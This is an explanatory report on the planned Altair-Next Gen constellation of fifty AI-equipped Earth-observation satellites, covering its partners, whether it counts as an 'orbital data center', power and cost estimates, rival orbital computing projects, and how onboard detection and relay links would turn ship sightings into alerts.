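# Altair-Next Gen: the $1 billion French-Emirati plan for an orbital AI data center

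## What was announced in Paris and who is behind it

Altair-Next Gen is a planned fleet of fifty satellites that would observe the Earth, analyse their images and measurements in orbit using artificial intelligence, and send short alerts to the ground instead of raw pictures. Marlan Space, an Abu Dhabi space technology investor, and Loft Orbital, a French-American satellite operator, signed the plan on 9 September 2026 at the International Space Summit in Paris. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, attended the signing. The companies put the investment at $1 billion, and a technology news site called the project an "orbital data center" that month.

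### What the companies promise

Orbitworks, a joint venture of Marlan Space and Loft Orbital, published the fullest account of the plan on its website the same day, in the press release *World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space announced by the president* (Hoban, 2026). The plan begins with an "initial phase" of fifty satellites with radar, optical and other sensors. The sensors vary between satellites, as Loft Orbital explained in Via Satellite's *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation*.

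An Earth-observation satellite uses instruments to record the planet's surface. An optical camera needs daylight and a clear sky, but radar also works at night and through cloud because it sends out its own radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes. A constellation is a group of satellites that an operator runs as one system.

Most Earth-observation satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Orbitworks gave a height of 500 km for its first satellite in The National's *UAE launches first homegrown satellite and plans to sell it* (2026). The time for one trip around the Earth follows from Kepler's third law:

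T = 2π √(a³ / μ)

Here a is the distance from the centre of the Earth, about 6,371 + 500 = 6,871 km, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². The formula gives roughly 5,670 seconds, or 94.5 minutes. The satellite therefore circles the Earth about fifteen times a day and cannot stay over one place.

This motion also limits the downlink, the radio or laser link that carries data from the satellite to the ground. A ground station can receive data directly from a satellite only while the satellite is above the station's horizon, which is less than twelve minutes per pass at a height of 500 km. A conventional operator waits for a pass, downloads the images and processes them on the ground. According to Hoban, the user gets the result hours later.

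The companies want to shorten the wait by doing the analysis in orbit. Engineers train an AI model on the ground, using many examples, to recognise things such as ships or plumes of smoke. Running the trained model on new data, which is called inference, takes far less computing than training it. Each satellite would run inference on what its own sensors record and then transmit "the event, not the raw imagery". According to the release, the user would get an alert within seconds.

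The first uses the companies list are maritime domain awareness (knowing which ships are where and what they are doing), wildfire detection, disaster response, and security for ports and other critical infrastructure. They expect French, European and Emirati government users as well as commercial ones. They justify the number of satellites, fifty, by arguing that one would always be close to an unfolding event, making observation continuous instead of periodic.

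The promise of results within seconds is recent. In June 2026, Orbitworks still told The National that customers would receive results within minutes of a command, from a constellation of ten satellites that could photograph a given place every three hours. The two figures may measure different things, since a satellite that receives a command must first reach its target, while the September figure seems to count from when a satellite already overhead detects something.

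### The companies and their tasks

Marlan Space and Loft Orbital lead the consortium. The day before the signing, the Emirati conglomerate IHC agreed to buy 80% of Marlan Space. Marlan Space's chief executive, Hamdullah Mohib, signed for the company in Paris and also runs Orbitworks. He was Afghanistan's ambassador in Washington and later its national security adviser.

Loft Orbital, with bases in San Francisco and Toulouse, supplies most of the space experience. It flies other organisations' instruments and software on satellites it operates, so customers don't have to build or run a spacecraft. In Hoban's release, the company reports more than 100 payloads (instruments or computers that a satellite carries for a user) and 20 AI missions in orbit. For Altair-Next Gen, it contributes satellite platforms, onboard software and expertise in operating a constellation.

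Orbitworks builds the satellites. Marlan Space and Loft Orbital founded it in 2024, after the government of the United Arab Emirates had sought to buy a "sovereign" constellation, according to ISS Tracker's *Loft Orbital expands into full-service constellation deals*. "Sovereign" here means that a state can use the system without permission from another state or a foreign company. The factory covers about 50,000 square feet (4,600 square metres) in Abu Dhabi's KEZAD industrial zone, where engineers assemble satellites in a cleanroom and test them in vacuum chambers and on a vibration table. SceneNow (2026) reported an investment of around $200 million in the factory and a planned output of ten satellites a year, with room to grow to fifty. The satellites are also operated from this site once they are in orbit.

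Three other companies have narrower roles. Mistral, a French AI developer, is joining the consortium to supply models to run on board the satellites, according to tbreak, a technology site that drew on the Emirati state news agency. BlackSky, an American company that operates its own imaging satellites, will provide optical satellites modeled on its third-generation satellite, Gen-3. MaiaSpace, a subsidiary of the European rocket maker ArianeGroup, is the "preferred" launch provider, though this does not necessarily mean that anyone has ordered a launch from it.

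All six are companies. According to the press release's title, the French president announced the project, but according to its text, Marlan Space and Loft Orbital announced and signed the plan with Macron present. "Europe and the UAE", as a later headline put it, therefore means a private deal with political backing. Some of that backing is practical, as the French space agency, CNES, is already a customer of Orbitworks, which Dudley (2026) reported in August in *UAE's space industry expands with more private satellites*. The Portuguese technology site Pixel Magazine, in *Constelação Altair* (2026), summarized the arrangement as Macron lending his patronage and Abu Dhabi paying.

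The European Space Agency is not part of the consortium either. On 16 September, one week after the Paris announcement, it signed a letter of intent with Mistral, separate from Altair-Next Gen, to explore using Mistral's models in the agency's engineering and Earth-observation work (ESA, 2026).

### From ten satellites to fifty

The project began on a smaller scale in May 2025, when Orbitworks announced Altair, a constellation of ten satellites. According to The Express Tribune, Orbitworks chose Loft Orbital's Longbow platform, which derives from Airbus's Arrow satellite body, and expected each satellite to work for up to eight years. A platform, or bus, supplies power, steering and communications to a satellite's instruments. Mohib has said the name refers to the Altair personal computer of 1975, for which Microsoft wrote a version of the programming language Basic. He wants customers to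 direct a satellite through an app, and in June he called the project "the App Store moment for satellites".

Both large figures in the September announcement were already public in the spring. In May 2026 SceneNow reported that Orbitworks planned to invest $1 billion over five years and to launch one satellite in October, nine in 2027 and forty more in the following years. At the factory's planned rate of ten a year, the last forty would take four years and complete the fleet around 2031, which is consistent with the five-year budget. The signing in Paris added a wider set of partners, a dedicated French company to hold the system, the name Altair-Next Gen and the president's presence.

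By then the first satellite was on its way. In August the cargo arm of the airline Emirates flew Altair-1 from Dubai to Los Angeles in a Boeing 777 freighter, according to STAT Times' *Emirates SkyCargo flies UAE's AI satellite to US*. An industry profile, WSBW's *Orbitworks*, lists five kinds of sensor for the Altair satellites:

- an optical camera
- a short-wave infrared sensor
- a thermal sensor, which measures heat
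- a hyperspectral sensor, which splits light into many narrow bands and so helps to tell materials apart
- a radio-frequency receiver, which picks up signals such as those of a ship's radar

A processor from the American chip maker Nvidia analyses the data on board. The list doesn't include imaging radar, although radar is the first sensor listed in the September release. Unless Orbitworks changes the design of the first ten satellites, radar will have to come with later ones.

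Altair-1 has since launched. The National's *First UAE-built commercial satellite completes historic launch in major step forward* (2026) reported the launch on Friday 2 October. The same day, Emarat Al Youm's *انطلاق «الطائر-1» أول قمر صناعي إماراتي تجاري لرصد الأرض* (2026), using text from the state news agency, described it as successful.

The rocket was most likely the Falcon 9 of SpaceX's Transporter-18 mission, a shared flight for small satellites. Orbitworks had named California as the launch site, and WSBW had given 1 October as the date. NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026) records that the mission left Vandenberg in California at 11:32 that morning, local time. Next Spaceflight, a website that tracks launches, lists the flight as a success with 130 payloads. Neither page names Altair-1, so the match is based only on place and date. The time difference can explain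 why the Emirati reports differ by one day. Liftoff came at 10:32 on Thursday evening in Abu Dhabi, so a satellite that separated from the rocket an hour and a half later would have done so on Friday.

As of early December 2026, neither Orbitworks nor Loft Orbital appears to have published an image from Altair-1 or a result from its onboard computer. Engineers normally spend weeks or months checking a new satellite before it enters service, so two months without published results is little evidence of whether Altair-1 works. The other nine satellites are due in 2027.

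### Which satellites make up the fifty

The companies have left it somewhat unclear whether the fifty satellites include the first ten, but most of the evidence suggests that they do. The schedule in SceneNow adds up to fifty only if the first ten are counted. Via Satellite describes an expansion of the Altair constellation "from 10 satellites to 50 satellites", and Hoban writes that the factory can take the programme from ten to fifty. Pierre-Damien Vaujour, the chief executive of Loft Orbital, gave the clearest evidence. Speaking of the new constellation in the release, he looked forward to seeing "the first of those satellites" launch within weeks, and the only satellite then about to launch was Altair-1.

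Altair is probably the first ten satellites of Altair-Next Gen, in which case the September plan would add forty to those Orbitworks was already building. Some evidence suggests that the two are separate. In the same release, Mohib refers to "Altair and Altair-Next Gen", and Loft Orbital's website still presents Altair as a constellation of ten, alongside the $1 billion programme. But the first ten satellites could simply have kept their old name within the larger fleet.

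BlackSky's role is less clear. According to the release, Orbitworks produces the satellites in Abu Dhabi. But according to Via Satellite, BlackSky is to provide its own satellites "as part of the constellation" and has not specified how many. Pixel Magazine named BlackSky as the supplier of the satellites in general, which cannot be right for the ten that Orbitworks already had in production.

No published figure settles whether the fifty satellites include BlackSky's. Via Satellite's wording suggests they do, as does Mohib's description of fifty satellites "in groups with different capabilities". In that case, Orbitworks will either build fewer than forty more or assemble some of BlackSky's satellites in Abu Dhabi to BlackSky's design. Otherwise, the fleet will exceed fifty.

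### Where the "orbital data center" came from

The most widely repeated description of the project seems to come from a headline on the technology site TechRadar. On 28 September, nearly three weeks after the signing, Amir (2026), in *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center*, described fifty connected "computers" and a central "LLM store" where users choose an open-source model. An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model trained on text to read and write language. No earlier use of the full set of phrases has been found. The headline puts "computers" and "LLM store" in quotation marks, which suggests a quotation, but the source is unknown.

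Earlier coverage differed over other things. By Pixel Magazine's summary, the news site Sifted described a contract between Marlan Space and Loft Orbital, while Bloomberg described a consortium that intended to invest. The companies' own vocabulary was different again:

| TechRadar's headline | The companies' words |
|---|---|
| "orbital data center" | "artificial intelligence satellite infrastructure" |
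| "50 connected 'computers'" | fifty satellites with "always-on connectivity and onboard compute" |
| "LLM store" | "AI application store"; on Loft Orbital's website, a "marketplace of AI agents and software applications" |
| "open source model" | models "from several providers" |

"Connected computers" is a fair paraphrase if "connected" means that each satellite can reach its users at any time. The phrase can also suggest fifty machines that pool their computing power, as the servers in a data center do. Mohib describes groups "working as one system," which could mean that satellites pass tasks to one another, but they can do that without splitting a single computation among them.

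The term "LLM store" is narrower than the original description. The companies' store would offer applications and AI models, and a model that detects ships or forest fires in images need not handle language. Mohib was already comparing the idea to an app store in June, before the headline appeared.

Nothing in Hoban's description of the store corresponds to the words "open source". It says that customers choose among models from various suppliers and share the satellites that run them. The phrase may come from Mistral, since it has released many of its models for anyone to download. But a provider can also offer closed models through a store, and a model that anyone can download does not necessarily meet the stricter definitions of open source.

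Under the headline, Amir's one-sentence summary is much closer to what the companies signed: "50 AI-equipped Earth observation satellites and an in-orbit model marketplace".

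## Is it a data center?

A data center on the ground is a building full of computers that run customers' software and store their data. The customers and the sources of the data can be anywhere with a network connection. In an orbital data center, the computers are on satellites, and the operator sells general computing, including for data from Earth.

Altair-Next Gen is a shared fleet of observation satellites with computers on board, so by this definition it is not an orbital data center. Many companies use the term loosely, though. SpaceNews' *Aethero developing Titan satellite to advance space-based data center ambitions* describes a start-up whose previous satellite, Phobos, was a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard ten-centimetre cubes) with tens of watts of power, about as much as a laptop uses. The full title of DCD's *Orbital data centers?*, an analysis in the data-center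 trade press, continues "Or just distributed LEO compute?" (LEO is low Earth orbit).

### Three services under one name

Companies sell three different services as data centers in space, and these need very different amounts of power.

Onboard processing, the analysis of sensor data on the satellite that collected it, can cut the wait for results from hours to minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Space Computing*. For this work, the company recommends its Jetson Orin, a compact computer module also used in robots and drones.

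A satellite can also offer computing to other satellites. A spacecraft with a good camera and a weak computer could send its images over a laser link to a neighbour with a stronger computer for analysis. The Canadian operator Kepler Communications has built a network for this. SatNews (2026) reported that it has ten satellites with four Jetson Orin modules each, terabytes of storage, and laser links that let a task run across several satellites. One customer, the Californian start-up Sophia Space, plans to load its data-center software onto a Kepler satellite and then try to run it on several spacecraft at once, according to an April 2026 Network World article reproduced on longform.social.

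The most ambitious service is computing for users on Earth. An AI company would rent processors in orbit as it now rents them in Virginia or Ireland, sending data up and getting results back. Supporters argue that large data centers on the ground are running short of land, electricity and cooling. SpaceX wants its satellites to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (company application, quoted in Fortune, 2026). No other service competes with data centers on the ground or needs power on their scale.

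Some companies combine these services. Axiom Space's *Orbital Data Centers* offers cloud computing to "space and terrestrial users" and projects growth from kilowatts to megawatts after 2030. Nvidia sells processors for all of these services and separates its products by scale, with Jetson Orin for AI on board a spacecraft and the much more powerful Space-1 Vera Rubin module for orbital data centers.

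### Where Altair-Next Gen fits

Altair-Next Gen is a form of onboard processing, since its satellites would analyse what their own sensors record. The best argument for calling it a data center is that customers would share the machines through the application store, much as cloud customers rent time on someone else's servers and choose the software. Hoban wrote in the September release that "one constellation serves many programmes at the same time". Loft Orbital's *Loft Launches Dedicated AI for Space Business Unit* (2026) calls this business "On-Orbit AI Infrastructure" and describes a network of partners who would supply applications.

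Small size alone doesn't rule out the label either. On the ground, operators call a shipping container with a few servers an "edge data center". An observation satellite also has idle time, such as over open ocean when no customer has ordered an image. Its operator could in principle sell that time for other calculations.

The companies have not announced any service that would process data supplied by users on Earth, which a satellite could do without a camera. Every use they list, from ship tracking to wildfire detection, starts with a measurement by one of the satellites, so an Altair satellite would have nothing to analyse without its sensors.

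The computers also work together differently. A large data center can spread one calculation over thousands of processors, which exchange data constantly through fast cables. The companies have published no plan to do this with their satellites, and no speeds for links between them.

Loft Orbital's own wording also counts against calling Altair-Next Gen a data center. In *YAM-8* (2025), an account of the first satellite on its Longbow platform, the company promised customers enough computing power to run AI "at the edge". Edge computing means processing data close to where it originates, usually to avoid sending all of it to a data center.

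The case against calling Altair-Next Gen a data center is therefore stronger. It resembles a cloud service because it is shared, but its customers would be paying for information about the Earth's surface, and the computing is a means of producing it. This could change if the satellites carry fast links and begin to process images from other spacecraft. Altair-Next Gen would then offer a service like Kepler's, but it still wouldn't process data from Earth.

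### How much power fifty satellites would have

Electrical power limits how much computing a satellite can do. Neither Orbitworks nor Loft Orbital appears to have published the computing power of an Altair satellite, and neither The National nor WSBW names the model of its Nvidia processor.

The satellite platform, Longbow, gives a better clue to the available power. ESA's *GSTP co-funds development for new Loft Orbital satellite platform* (2025) traces it to Airbus's Arrow 150. Airbus US's data sheet, *ARROW150*, lists an average payload power of 250 W at the end of the satellite's life and a peak of 700 W. The payload includes the sensors and the AI computer.

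The average is lower than the peak partly because a satellite at 500 km can spend up to 36 minutes of each 94.5-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, where it runs on batteries. Designers of orbital data centers avoid most of this darkness by choosing a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the solar panels in almost constant sunlight. That orbit suits radar but is poor for optical cameras, because the ground below is always near sunrise or sunset and dimly lit. Operators of camera satellites therefore usually accept regular time in shadow to get better pictures.

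The table below estimates the power of fifty satellites under different assumptions and compares the estimates with the power of a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell processors and a one-gigawatt data-center site. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a Blackwell rack can consume 120 kW, according to SpaceNexus' *AI in Orbit*.

| Assumption for each satellite | Fifty satellites | Share of a 120 kW rack | Share of a 1 GW site |
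|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W, the Arrow 150's average payload power | 12.5 kW | 10% | 1/80,000 |
| 500 W, a round figure for computing alone | 25 kW | 21% | 1/40,000 |
| 700 W, the Arrow 150's peak payload power | 35 kW | 29% | 1/29,000 |
| 820 W, the highest average for the larger Arrow 450 | 41 kW | 34% | 1/24,000 |

The last row uses Airbus US's *ARROW 450* (2023) as an upper range for bigger satellites. The 25 kW figure is generous for satellites like the first ten, since it assumes the computer gets twice the average power available to the whole payload.

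The estimate could be wrong because Longbow may supply a different amount of power from the Arrow 150. The two already differ in payload mass. SatNow's *Loft Orbital Adds 10 Airbus Longbow Satellites and Apex Nova Platform* puts Longbow's limit at 85 kg, while the Airbus data sheet gives 100 kg for the Arrow 150. Later satellites may also be larger. BlackSky would supply some on its own platform, and Loft Orbital has bought a bigger, high-power platform from the American manufacturer Apex, according to its *Loft Expands Commoditized Satellite Bus Inventory for Rapid Constellation Deployments* (2026), but didn't assign it to Altair-Next Gen.

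These uncertainties don't change the order of magnitude. If every satellite had 2 kW for computing, four times the generous estimate, all fifty would have less power than a single 120 kW rack needs. Satellites for orbital data centers are much larger. The manufacturer Muon Space has designed one that supplies 20 kW to its payload and could reach 100 kW, according to Via Satellite's *Muon Space Debuts High-Power ‘Ultra’ Satellite Designed for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Even at 20 kW, it would supply more payload power than fifty Arrow 150s do on average combined. Muon plans to deliver the first in 2028.

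The Altair satellites can still be useful for AI despite their low power. The most powerful Jetson Orin module draws 15 to 60 W, and a satellite that analyses one image at a time needs far less computing than a service that answers millions of users. A later section covers which models fit on such hardware.

### The rival projects

Several organisations already have AI computers in orbit. Apart from Kepler's network, the best-known example is Starcloud-1, which the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025. It carries one Nvidia H100, a processor built for data centers on the ground. The satellite ran Google's language model Gemma and transmitted a greeting the model had written, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. An H100 can draw up to 700 W, which equals the peak payload power of an Arrow 150. In May 2026, Starcloud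 chose SpaceX's Starlink laser links for its planned data centers, according to a headline by Carroll in Converge! Network Digest.

Google's Project Suncatcher, by contrast, starts with a design for a large cluster. Introl's *First Orbital Data Center Nodes Reach Space* summarizes Google's plan for 81 satellites that would fly within a radius of one kilometre. At such short distances, laser links could connect the satellites' processors fast enough for them to share a calculation. Google had planned to fly two prototypes in early 2027, but Euronews' *Could the future of AI data centres be in space?* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had already launched a prototype satellite with its own AI chips.

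China's approach is closer to Altair's. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first twelve satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which process data in orbit and exchange it by laser. The developers reported a capacity of up to 744 trillion operations per second for each satellite and five quadrillion for the twelve together. They plan 2,800 satellites.

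SpaceX's plan, Starmind, is by far the largest. The company applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million satellites, according to a notice by the FCC (2026), the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite radio in the United States. The agency approved the plan on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the deadlines:

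- one satellite by November 2033
- 10% of the total by November 2035
- 50% by November 2038
- the rest by November 2040

To get from the second deadline to the third, SpaceX would have to add 400,000 satellites in three years, or about 365 a day. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres and their orbital heights as 500 to 1,002 km.

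EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) explains that the FCC granted part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest. The satellites would mainly communicate by laser, and the radio frequencies the FCC authorised are for backup and emergency communication. Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the plan over debris, collisions and damage to astronomy. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. It didn't establish that the system would work or make money, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that questions about technical feasibility remain.

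Smaller companies have announced similarly ambitious plans. Smith cites a list of nine companies that want to build orbital data centers, compiled by the Secure World Foundation, a research organisation for space policy. The start-up Orbital wants 100,000 satellites (Kuper, *Orbital unveils ambitious plan for 100k-satellite constellation*). By June 2026 it had raised $5 million and was preparing a test flight for 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit*).

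Europe is still at the design stage. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space led an EU-funded study called ASCEND, completed in 2024. It found that Europe could build one gigawatt of orbital data centers by 2050, but that they would reduce carbon emissions only if a new rocket were developed that emitted about a tenth as much over its life cycle as existing ones. Thales Alenia Space has since joined the American network company Cisco to design a computing system in orbit. They aim for full operation in the early 2030s, according to Euronews' *Is space the next home for Europe's data centres?* (3 December 2026).

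Abu Dhabi has a separate space computing project that is easy to confuse with Altair-Next Gen. The start-up Madari Space, which is not part of the Altair-Next Gen consortium, wants to store and process data in orbit and had planned a first test payload for 2026.

| Project | Main purpose | Scale or power | Processors | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altair-Next Gen | analysing its own observations | 50 satellites, about 25 kW (estimate) | Nvidia, model unpublished | one satellite launched, October 2026 |
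| Kepler | computing for other satellites | 10 satellites | 40 Jetson Orin modules | in orbit, with customers |
| Starcloud-1 | testing computing for Earth | 1 satellite | 1 Nvidia H100 | launched November 2025 |
| Suncatcher | computing for Earth | 81 satellites in the design | Google's AI chips | prototype launched by October 2026 |
| Starmind | computing for Earth | up to 1 million satellites | unspecified | US approval in part, November 2026 |
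| Three-Body | processing data in orbit | 2,800 satellites planned | up to 744 trillion operations per second each | 12 satellites launched, May 2025 |
| ASCEND | computing for Earth | 1 GW by 2050 | none chosen | study completed, 2024 |
| Madari Space | storage and processing | small test payload | unspecified | first test planned for 2026 |

### Why heat, radiation and launch cost matter less here

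Orbital data centers don't need water for cooling, which Smith attributes to the cold of space. But cold surroundings don't by themselves make cooling easy. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips and out of the building. A satellite flies in a near-vacuum and can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

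P = ε σ A T⁴

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, or 27 °C, one square metre radiates about 413 W. The 250 W of an Arrow 150's payload therefore needs 0.6 square metres of radiating surface, about the area of the platform's Earth-facing deck. A 120 kW rack needs 290 square metres, one megawatt needs 2,400, and one gigawatt needs 2.4 square kilometres.

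These figures are approximate. A panel that radiates from both sides can be half as large, and a hotter radiator can be smaller, but heat from the Sun and the Earth adds to the area needed. Cooling an Altair satellite is an ordinary design task, but radiators and solar panels dominate the structure of a large orbital data center. Cowboy Space, an American start-up, plans a satellite of about one megawatt that measures 132 by 73 metres and carries five racks of Nvidia's latest processors, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage Into a 1* (2026).

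Space radiation, fast charged particles from the Sun and deep space, damages electronics in two ways. A single particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory, which can corrupt data or crash a program, as the technology site Nexairi explains. The dose also builds up over the years and wears out the chip.

Google tested its chips for long-term radiation damage with a proton beam. According to Introl, the chips' memory began to show irregularities only after almost three times the dose that Google expects behind shielding in five years. This is encouraging for the chips' lifetime, but particles could still cause sudden errors. If a particle disrupted each chip once a month, a cluster of 10,000 chips working on one calculation would suffer an error about every four minutes and would need ways to detect it and carry on.

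At the same rate, an Altair satellite with one chip would have one error a month. Small space computers already have simple protections. Defense Advancement describes one model with error-correcting memory and a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer when it stops responding. The operator might lose an image during a restart, but the next satellite could take another. An undetected error is more serious because it could produce a false alert or hide a real event, but the operator can reduce that risk by running the analysis twice.

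Launch cost is the main economic obstacle for orbital data centers that serve Earth. According to Introl, Google estimated that orbital computing could match the cost of data centers on the ground if launch prices fall below $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s. But Google compared the yearly cost per kilowatt of launching and operating the satellites with only the energy cost of an equivalent data center on the ground, and it assumed that the satellites last about five years.

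A rough calculation shows why the launch price matters. Cowboy Space expects its rocket to lift a little over 15,000 kg and put one megawatt of computing in orbit. If the satellite accounts for all that mass, it weighs about 15 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs $3,000 per kilowatt, or $600 a year over five years. On the ground, supplying one kilowatt all year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But at $3,500 per kilogram, roughly the price of a full Falcon 9 today, launch alone costs $10,500 per kilowatt each year, fifteen times as much as the electricity.

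This calculation leaves out the cost of building the satellites and replacing those that fail. Cowboy Space would need 20,000 launches to make its computing cheaper than on the ground, according to Nexithon Technologies. At one megawatt per launch, those launches would put 20 gigawatts in orbit.

Launch is a modest expense for Altair-Next Gen. If the 235 kg that SatNow gives for Longbow excludes the payload, a fully loaded satellite weighs about 320 kg. At an assumed $7,000 per kilogram on a shared rocket, its launch would cost $2.2 million. The $1 billion budget is $20 million per satellite, so launch would take about a ninth. More importantly, the sensors have to be in orbit anyway, so Orbitworks only needs to decide whether adding a computer is worth the extra mass and power. Sending less data and getting results sooner can justify the addition even if computing on the ground is much cheaper.

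### The "world's largest" claim

The press release calls Altair-Next Gen the "world's largest artificial intelligence satellite infrastructure", and its title shortens this to "World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space". Hoban gives two figures for its size, fifty satellites and $1 billion, but neither measures computing power.

The claim is currently false. Altair-Next Gen had no satellites in orbit when the companies announced it, and it has one now if Altair-1 counts. Kepler has ten satellites with forty AI modules, and the Three-Body constellation began with twelve satellites. Loft Orbital's older fleet is also larger, with more than 15 satellites launched by July 2026.

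It is also hard to say who holds the record today. The Network World article called Kepler's network the largest compute cluster in space. If Kepler uses the most powerful version of Jetson Orin, which Nvidia rates at 275 trillion operations per second, its forty modules total 11 quadrillion, about twice the figure for the first Chinese satellites. With the smallest version, the total would be well below the Chinese figure. Manufacturers also count operations in different ways, so such totals are only roughly comparable.

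Whether the claim will hold depends on what rivals build by about 2031, when the fleet could be complete. Fifty satellites with one AI module each would have only ten more modules than Kepler has now. Altair-Next Gen plans far fewer satellites than the Three-Body constellation, Orbital or Starmind, and a single large satellite from Muon Space or Cowboy Space could have more power than the whole fleet.

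The companies compare better on funding, at least against start-ups. Their $1 billion is 200 times what Orbital had raised in June, though Orbital's plan has 2,000 times as many satellites. But SpaceX could spend far more on Starmind, and the $1 billion is planned investment rather than money already spent.

The claim is more plausible if it is narrowed to mean the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites on which outside customers can run AI models of their choice. None of the rivals in the table has announced exactly that service on fifty satellites. Other observation companies could build it first, and NVIDIA says one of them, Planet Labs, uses NVIDIA processors to analyse images in orbit.

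## How fifty satellites would turn an observation into an alert

Maritime surveillance is the first use the companies list, and one of its standard tasks is finding ships whose crews have switched off their tracking signal. Large ships must carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course by radio. Crews that fish illegally or carry sanctioned cargo sometimes turn it off. The ship then disappears from tracking maps, but cameras and radars in orbit can still detect it.

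### The conventional chain

Suppose a coast guard notices that a ship's signal is missing and orders an image from a conventional satellite operator. The operator can send the order to the satellite only when it is above one of the operator's ground stations, so the order may wait for hours. The satellite then has to reach the ship, which can take hours more. It takes the picture within seconds and stores it until it reaches the next ground station.

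How long the image waits for that station depends on where the operator's antennas are. A satellite in a polar orbit passes a station near the pole on nearly every 94.5-minute circuit, so a finished image waits about 40 minutes on average. The same satellite comes within view of a station in southern Europe only a few times a day, so an image can wait eight hours.

A satellite with a 500-megabit-per-second radio would need 160 seconds to send a 10-gigabyte (80-gigabit) scene. Each pass keeps it in view of the ground station for less than twelve minutes, so it could send at most four such scenes, and the coast guard's image may have to wait behind others. On the ground, computers correct the image and match it to map coordinates, and an analyst looks for the ship.

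The September release gives the total delay as hours, but Loft Orbital's customer guide, *AI in Space, Made Simple* (2025), says "minutes or hours". The guide is more accurate because an operator with many ground stations and automatic processing can be much faster than one with a single station and a team of analysts.

### The planned chain

With Altair-Next Gen, the customer would describe the event in advance, using an instruction such as "Watch these sea lanes for dark ships," one of the examples in Loft Orbital's guide. Software would use the instruction to choose sensors, detection models and satellites. When one of the satellites passed over the area, it would take an image, and a model on board would search it for ships.

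The model can be small. In the Kratos podcast *What's the Path Forward for AI in Space?*, Paul Lasserre, who runs Loft Orbital's AI business, suggested detecting illegal fishing with YOLO, a family of compact image-recognition networks that locate and label objects in a single pass over the image.

An image can't show whether a ship is transmitting, so the software also has to compare the ships it finds with recent AIS reports. The companies haven't said whether this would happen on board or on the ground. Either could work, since a list of ship positions is a small file.

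The satellite then sends a message that Loft Orbital compares to an SMS. It contains the coordinates, the time, a confidence level and a reference to the stored image. Lasserre puts its size at a few kilobytes. A one-kilobyte alert is one ten-millionth the size of the 10-gigabyte scene, and the same 500-megabit radio could send it in 16 microseconds.

The satellite keeps the image after sending an alert, so the customer can ask for it to be downloaded first at the next ground station. Larger models there can search it for the ship's name, nationality or fishing gear. In Lasserre's example, this happens about 20 minutes later. The release's phrase "the event, not the raw imagery" therefore describes only the first message. Customers will often want the image too, because onboard detectors make mistakes.

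The promised "seconds" start when a satellite overhead records the ship. They cover the onboard analysis and the message, but not the wait for a satellite to arrive after the crew switches off the transmitter. Loft Orbital's managers have also given more cautious estimates than the one in the release. Lasserre told Kratos that information should arrive in seconds, or in minutes at worst. In Loft Orbital's *Loft Signs Strategic Contract with CNES*, Vaujour said the French space agency's new constellation would lead to systems that deliver intelligence "in minutes".

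### The relay behind "always-on connectivity"

A satellite over the open ocean usually has no ground station in view. To send an alert at once, it needs a relay link, which passes the message through another satellite.

Loft Orbital has bought terminals for a relay called IDRS, according to Inmarsat's *Space Made Simple*. The Singaporean company Addvalue makes the terminals, and the relay satellites belong to Inmarsat, now part of the American operator Viasat. The relay satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where they circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot. From that height, each covers about a third of the planet. An alert travels from the observation satellite up to the relay satellite, down to one of Viasat's ground stations and on to the customer over the internet.

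The trip takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, according to *Inter-Satellite Data Relay Service*, an Addvalue presentation (Trachtman, 2024). Radio waves need only about 0.24 seconds to go up and down, so equipment and networks account for most of the delay. The link is available for up to 99% of each orbit. It drops out for about 20 seconds whenever the terminal switches relay satellites, and three such gaps would take up about 1% of an orbit.

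This is the most mature part of the plan. Capella Space, an American radar satellite company, first used the relay to send an imaging order in November 2020 (Werner, 2020, *Capella sends first task order through Inmarsat data relay*). By 2024, 22 working satellites carried a terminal, according to Trachtman. Capella's use shows that the relay shortens the start of the chain without any AI, because the operator no longer has to wait for a ground station before sending an order.

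Trachtman gives no data rate. The nearest published figure comes from Inmarsat Government, which sells fast ground terminals for the same network and says they average 600 to 700 kilobits per second. A satellite terminal may be slower, since its smaller antenna option measures only 20 by 10 centimetres. At 650 kilobits per second, a one-kilobyte alert would take 0.012 seconds to send, but a 10-gigabyte scene would take 34 hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, the alert would take only about 0.12 seconds.

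A fast alert therefore requires both the onboard AI and the relay. The relay is too slow to carry a large image, so the AI has to detect the ship on board and send only the alert. Without the relay, the satellite would still detect the ship in seconds, but it would have to hold the alert until it reached the next ground station.

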